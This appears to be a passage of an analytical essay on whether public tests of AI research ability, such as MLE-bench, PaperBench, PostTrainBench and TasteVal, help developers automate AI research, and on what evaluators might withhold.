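Agents record everything they try, including the failed ideas and unhelpful settings that people usually leave out of publications. Wen and colleagues expect these logs to help train later agents and spare researchers the same mistakes. Frontis-MA1 shows that training on such records can work, since its training examples came from programs that succeeded or that a model had repaired step by step.

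Public logs are less useful to leading companies than to everyone else, and add little to what those companies have, because their own agents produce far more logs on more relevant problems. Reading the logs takes hardly any computing power, but training on them or running thousands of new programs to check which ones work takes a cluster. If the ideas in the logs fail at larger scale, as the weak-to-strong method seemed to, they may also be less valuable than the records of how agents work.

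An agent could learn little about judgment from existing logs, because most of them come from tasks with simple scores. Kirgis and colleagues released expert reviews along with their agents' code and logs, except the detailed logs for the still-unpublished paper. Two rejected papers are far too few to train on, but developers can learn from them what to work on.

The reviewer may therefore be the part of an open-source agent that could do most to bring automation forward. In the shadow evaluations, the agents' own AI reviewer rejected every draft, so it may already be better at recognizing poor research than the agents are at doing good research. If so, a company could train agents to do better by using its verdicts as rewards. But both papers were bad, so a reviewer that rejected everything would have looked just as accurate. The AI Scientist's public reviewer agrees with conference decisions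 about as well as human reviewers agree with each other, which isn't very well. A public reviewer that could reliably pick out the few excellent papers would give every developer a way to train the skill that research agents most lack.

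## Whether evaluations of AI research ability speed up what they measure

Developers can train better research agents with anything that reliably separates good research from bad. This includes tests of AI's research ability, so the people who build these tests to warn others that automated research is approaching may also speed it up.

### How a test can help developers

The simplest way an evaluation can speed up the ability it measures is by creating competition. A public score lets a team show that its agent beats a rival's, which attracts researchers who might otherwise have worked on something else.

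A test can also become a training environment. Its makers write a task, collect the data and write a program that scores the result, and a developer needs the same three things to train an agent by reinforcement learning.

Evaluators may improve the agents they test. They try different prompts and scaffolds to find out what a model can do at its best, a process called elicitation, and a combination that works in a test may also work in real research. The result alone can also help developers if it shows them that a skill is within reach.

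Automation makes training environments matter more. When people did all the research, a published task helped a developer only if someone worked out how to raise the score. Agents can now do much of this work, as Anthropic's automated researcher did. Wen and colleagues, who built that researcher, concluded that designing good tests becomes the bottleneck, and METR found that models can't yet design useful ones. An evaluator who publishes a well-made research task therefore gives a company something it can't simply get from its own agents.

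### Four tests and why their makers built them

METR's RE-Bench sets seven research engineering problems and, as Kirgis and colleagues summarize it, compares agents with human experts under time limits.

OpenAI built two of the other main tests. One is *MLE-bench*, which Chan, Chowdhury and colleagues (2024) made because they wanted to understand the risk that automated engineers would speed up AI research. It gave agents 75 old Kaggle competitions and up to 24 hours for each. The best agent, running on OpenAI's o1-preview, did well enough for a medal in 16.9 percent of the competitions.

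*PaperBench* (Starace, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) tests whether agents can reproduce the experiments in 20 machine learning papers without seeing the original code. The researchers worked with the papers' authors to break the results into 8,316 requirements, and another model checked whether the agents met them. The best agent in their main comparison, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, scored 21 percent. The researchers meant the test to measure the kind of autonomy that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind track in their safety policies.

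*PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) tests how well AI agents do post-training, the work that turns a raw language model into a useful assistant. An agent gets a small model, one H100 graphics chip and ten hours to raise the model's score on one of seven benchmarks, which cover subjects such as mathematics and health advice. The best agent averaged 23.2 percent, compared with 51.1 percent for the versions the models' own developers had trained. The researchers hoped to track the automation of AI research and study its risks. One of their funders, the company Thoughtful, also wanted an open benchmark for people who work on post-training.

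Both OpenAI teams warned that automated research could outpace people's understanding of it, and both published their tests partly so that others could measure this. Neither team discussed whether its test would help anyone build agents that automate research. But Rank and colleagues acknowledged that insights into effective agents could advance capabilities as well as safety.

### From final check to training target

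A developer can use a benchmark as a final check, by training an agent on other tasks and running the benchmark at the end. It can also use the benchmark as a target, by training on the benchmark's tasks, adjusting prompts until the score rises, or keeping whichever version scores best. For example, the Darwin Gödel Machine, a system of coding agents that rewrite their own code, keeps agents based on their scores on two public coding benchmarks, according to Kirgis and colleagues.

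Evaluators sometimes do the adjusting themselves. Starace and colleagues noticed that most models stopped work early on PaperBench, so they removed the option to finish before time ran out and told the models to work in small steps. This raised the score of OpenAI's o1 from 13.2 to 24.4 percent, with the model itself unchanged, but lowered Claude 3.5 Sonnet's from 21 to 16.1 percent. Starace and colleagues published the prompts, but eleven months later Rank and colleagues still found agents quitting early.

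Within eight months of PostTrainBench's release, at least six projects had raised scores on it by reorganizing how agents plan, find data or keep records. *Training LLM Agents to Automate LLM Post-Training with RSI-Dojo* (Gao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) lists five of them, and *TrainExplorer* (2026) is another.

Gao and colleagues went further and taught the skill to a model. Their software looked for datasets and benchmarks in a library of existing evaluations and three years of papers from leading conferences. AI agents then set these up to run in a common format, and 281 of the 547 candidates became training environments. The researchers recorded stronger models working in these environments and trained an open-weight model with 35 billion parameters on the best recordings. Its PostTrainBench score rose from 13.1 to 30.0 percent, slightly above GPT-5.5's 27.8 percent in the same setup.

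PostTrainBench was formally the final check for Gao and colleagues, but it shaped their whole project. Their environments follow its format, and they searched logs on its website for the resources that other models had used and downloaded them in advance. The filters they describe cover size, reliability and difficulty, but not overlap with PostTrainBench's seven benchmarks. The team that trained *Frontis-MA1*, by contrast, removed every competition that overlapped with MLE-bench from its training tasks, which makes a final score better evidence of general ability. In both cases, though, the benchmark helped the developer see which skill to train.

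Safety is the second-largest category in Gao and colleagues' collection, with about 41 of the 281 environments. The people who made the datasets behind these environments probably wanted safer models, but they also helped to train agents that build models. This is a clear capability externality, although an agent that practices on safety tasks may also get better at making models safe. The collection also shows that an evaluator might achieve little by withholding one test of AI research, because software can turn almost any dataset with a score into a training environment.

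It is harder to show that any of this sped up progress at the frontier. Rank and colleagues expected scores of up to about 30 percent to come fairly easily, because raw models often fail only by answering in the wrong format. Gao and colleagues report that their agent's early gains typically came from fixing such formatting errors. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash scored 36.4 percent in the same setup without their training. The known beneficiaries are mostly universities and companies that trail the leaders. But leading companies rarely explain how they train their models, so they could be using these benchmarks heavily with little public evidence of it.

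### A test of choosing experiments

None of these tests isolates the skill that agents seem to lack most, judging what to try. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measures part of it. Jaffe and Sherburn had both worked on MLE-bench and PaperBench.

Two AIs split the work. The model under test proposes experiments and interprets the results, while a second model, always Claude Opus 4.8, writes and runs the code. Differences in score should therefore come from the choice of experiments rather than programming. The eight tasks cover subjects such as selecting training data and making models resist hostile prompts, and each attempt gets 40 hours of computing on one H100 chip. Twenty-four human experts directed the same coding model, at least two on each task, and the best human attempt set the standard.

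If an expert needs 40 hours of computing to reach a score and a model needs 20, the model is twice as efficient. Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient as the experts. An attempt cost about $280 with Opus 5.5 and about $9,100 with a human expert. The efficiency of the best models has doubled every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before that.

The 95 percent interval for the main result is wide, from 1.15 to 4.37, because models do far better on some tasks than on others. The quality of the models' final results, regardless of how much computing they used, has doubled only every 14.6 months, with no clear acceleration. Jaffe and Sherburn found no newly invented component in the 540 final model submissions they classified, though the human experts' submissions had none either. When the researchers hid the scoring method on four of the tasks, Opus 5.0's efficiency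 fell by about half, but four tasks are too few to be sure of this. Models seem to be getting much faster at finding good combinations of known methods, at least when they can see their score.

### What publishing TasteVal would give a developer

Jaffe and Sherburn keep the eight tasks private so that models can't learn the answers in advance. A developer who obtained them would find them as useful for training as for testing, because they are realistic problems with precise scores and room to improve far beyond the human level.

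But the tasks took only about 30 hours each to design and build, so a company could make a similar set in about six person-weeks. The human attempts cost far more, roughly $219,000 in total, but a developer who only wants to train agents doesn't need them. At $280 each, 10,000 training attempts would cost $2.8 million, which is too much for most universities but easily affordable for a leading company. Publishing the tasks would probably do more to ruin the test than to speed up AI.

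The method may be more useful to a company, and it is already public. Separating the choice of experiments from the coding lets a developer reward good choices alone, and Jaffe and Sherburn suspect that leading companies may not yet train for this skill directly. They also published full instructions for a task they didn't use, on selecting training text in nine languages. In another experiment, they asked models to predict the scores of 1,173 experiments from their descriptions. A company with thousands of agents has far more such descriptions and scores, and could train a model on them. But any company trying to automate research has good reason to look for ways to score the choice of experiments, so publication probably saved it little time.

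The paper also contains a recipe for a scaffold that keeps the model working between experiments until it has produced 200,000 tokens (small pieces of text) or the current experiment has finished. With this scaffold, Opus 5.0 was 1.38 times as efficient, a gain worth about 1.4 months of progress at the recent rate. The interval runs from 0.86 to 2.18, so there may have been no gain. Opus 5.0 with the scaffold also costs 42 percent more than the newer Opus 5.5 without it, which performs about as well. A recipe like this could therefore lose most of its value within one generation of models.

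A developer could learn from Jaffe and Sherburn's scores alone that models can already beat experts at choosing small experiments, and how fast they are improving. The more detailed findings also include practical advice. The strongest human experts first measured how much scores varied by chance, then ignored improvements smaller than that, whereas Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment. A developer could add that advice to a prompt the same day.

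### Why outside tests may be worth the risk

Leading companies probably gain little from published tests, because they have so many training environments of their own. Outsiders don't know how many, but even the Frontis-MA1 team assembled thousands, while RE-Bench, PaperBench and TasteVal have only 35 tasks combined. This argument is strongest for ordinary engineering, but for a skill that companies have neglected, even one good test might show them what to build.

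Governments would lose a lot without outside tests. In July, OpenAI announced that its model GPT-5.6 Sol had helped post-train a smaller model and saved its researchers several weeks. Kirgis and colleagues point out that the company's 81-page system card, its main safety document for the release, doesn't mention this. Chan and colleagues warn in their March paper on measuring automation that companies may also leave out weak test results or report them selectively. Mandatory reports would help, but the companies would still write them themselves.

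Outsiders can measure the same kind of work with PostTrainBench. Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, scored 9.9 percent, and Claude Opus 4.6 scored 23.2 percent about six months later. OpenAI has since used a shorter version of the benchmark in its safety reporting, so outsiders can compare its results with their own.

TasteVal could matter even more to governments. Jaffe and Sherburn put their trend into the AI Futures Project's forecasting model. The share of simulations in which better research judgment alone keeps progress accelerating rose from 51 to 88 percent, and the median date for superintelligence moved from mid-2030 to late 2028. They call these results naive extrapolations because they depend on a trend measured in single-chip experiments also holding for the largest projects. Even so, governments that need years to prepare would want to know that they may have a year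 and a half less than they thought, which seems worth more than the few weeks of work the paper might save a company.

### What evaluators can hold back

Evaluators already withhold some material, but they usually say this is to keep their tests valid, not to avoid speeding up AI. The two aims often lead to the same choice, because training agents on a task can both make the test less valid and improve the agents.

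Keeping tasks private makes results harder to trust. TasteVal's main result depends heavily on which eight tasks Jaffe and Sherburn chose, and outsiders can't judge whether those tasks are realistic or which of them favor AI. Other teams can't run the same test on the next model either. The privacy is also incomplete, because testing a commercial model on its developer's servers requires sending the tasks there. A contract can forbid the developer to keep them, but the evaluator has to trust the developer to comply.

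OpenAI published PaperBench's 20 papers and their grading criteria, added two papers for people developing agents, and kept a further set for internal use. Outsiders can examine the method, and OpenAI can check whether a model does suspiciously better on the public papers than on the private ones. But only OpenAI can make that comparison, and it also builds some of the models.

Delayed release eventually gives outsiders access, as in the shadow evaluations by Kirgis and colleagues. Each question works as a fresh test only until its paper appears, and experts needed days to grade the results, so the study covered only two papers. An evaluator with a larger set of tasks could publish old ones whenever new ones replace them. If models keep doubling their efficiency every three months, they will be four times as efficient after a six-month delay, and training on the old tasks may improve them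 less. Tasks that leave room for improvement far beyond the human level, as TasteVal's do, would keep more of their training value.

Withholding elicitation methods makes scores hard to interpret. If Starace and colleagues had published o1's 24.4 percent without the prompts, nobody could have reproduced it. Publishing only the 13.2 percent would have led readers to underestimate the model by almost half. An evaluator who finds an unusually powerful method could publish the higher score and share the method only with government testers and other evaluators. Outsiders would then be unable to check the score, just as redactions in METR's study of Anthropic left them unable to check its estimate of the speed-up.

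That downside is too great for an ordinary prompt, which developers would soon find and the next model may not need. It could be worth accepting for a method that teaches agents something no company has managed to train, such as recognizing that a whole line of research has failed.
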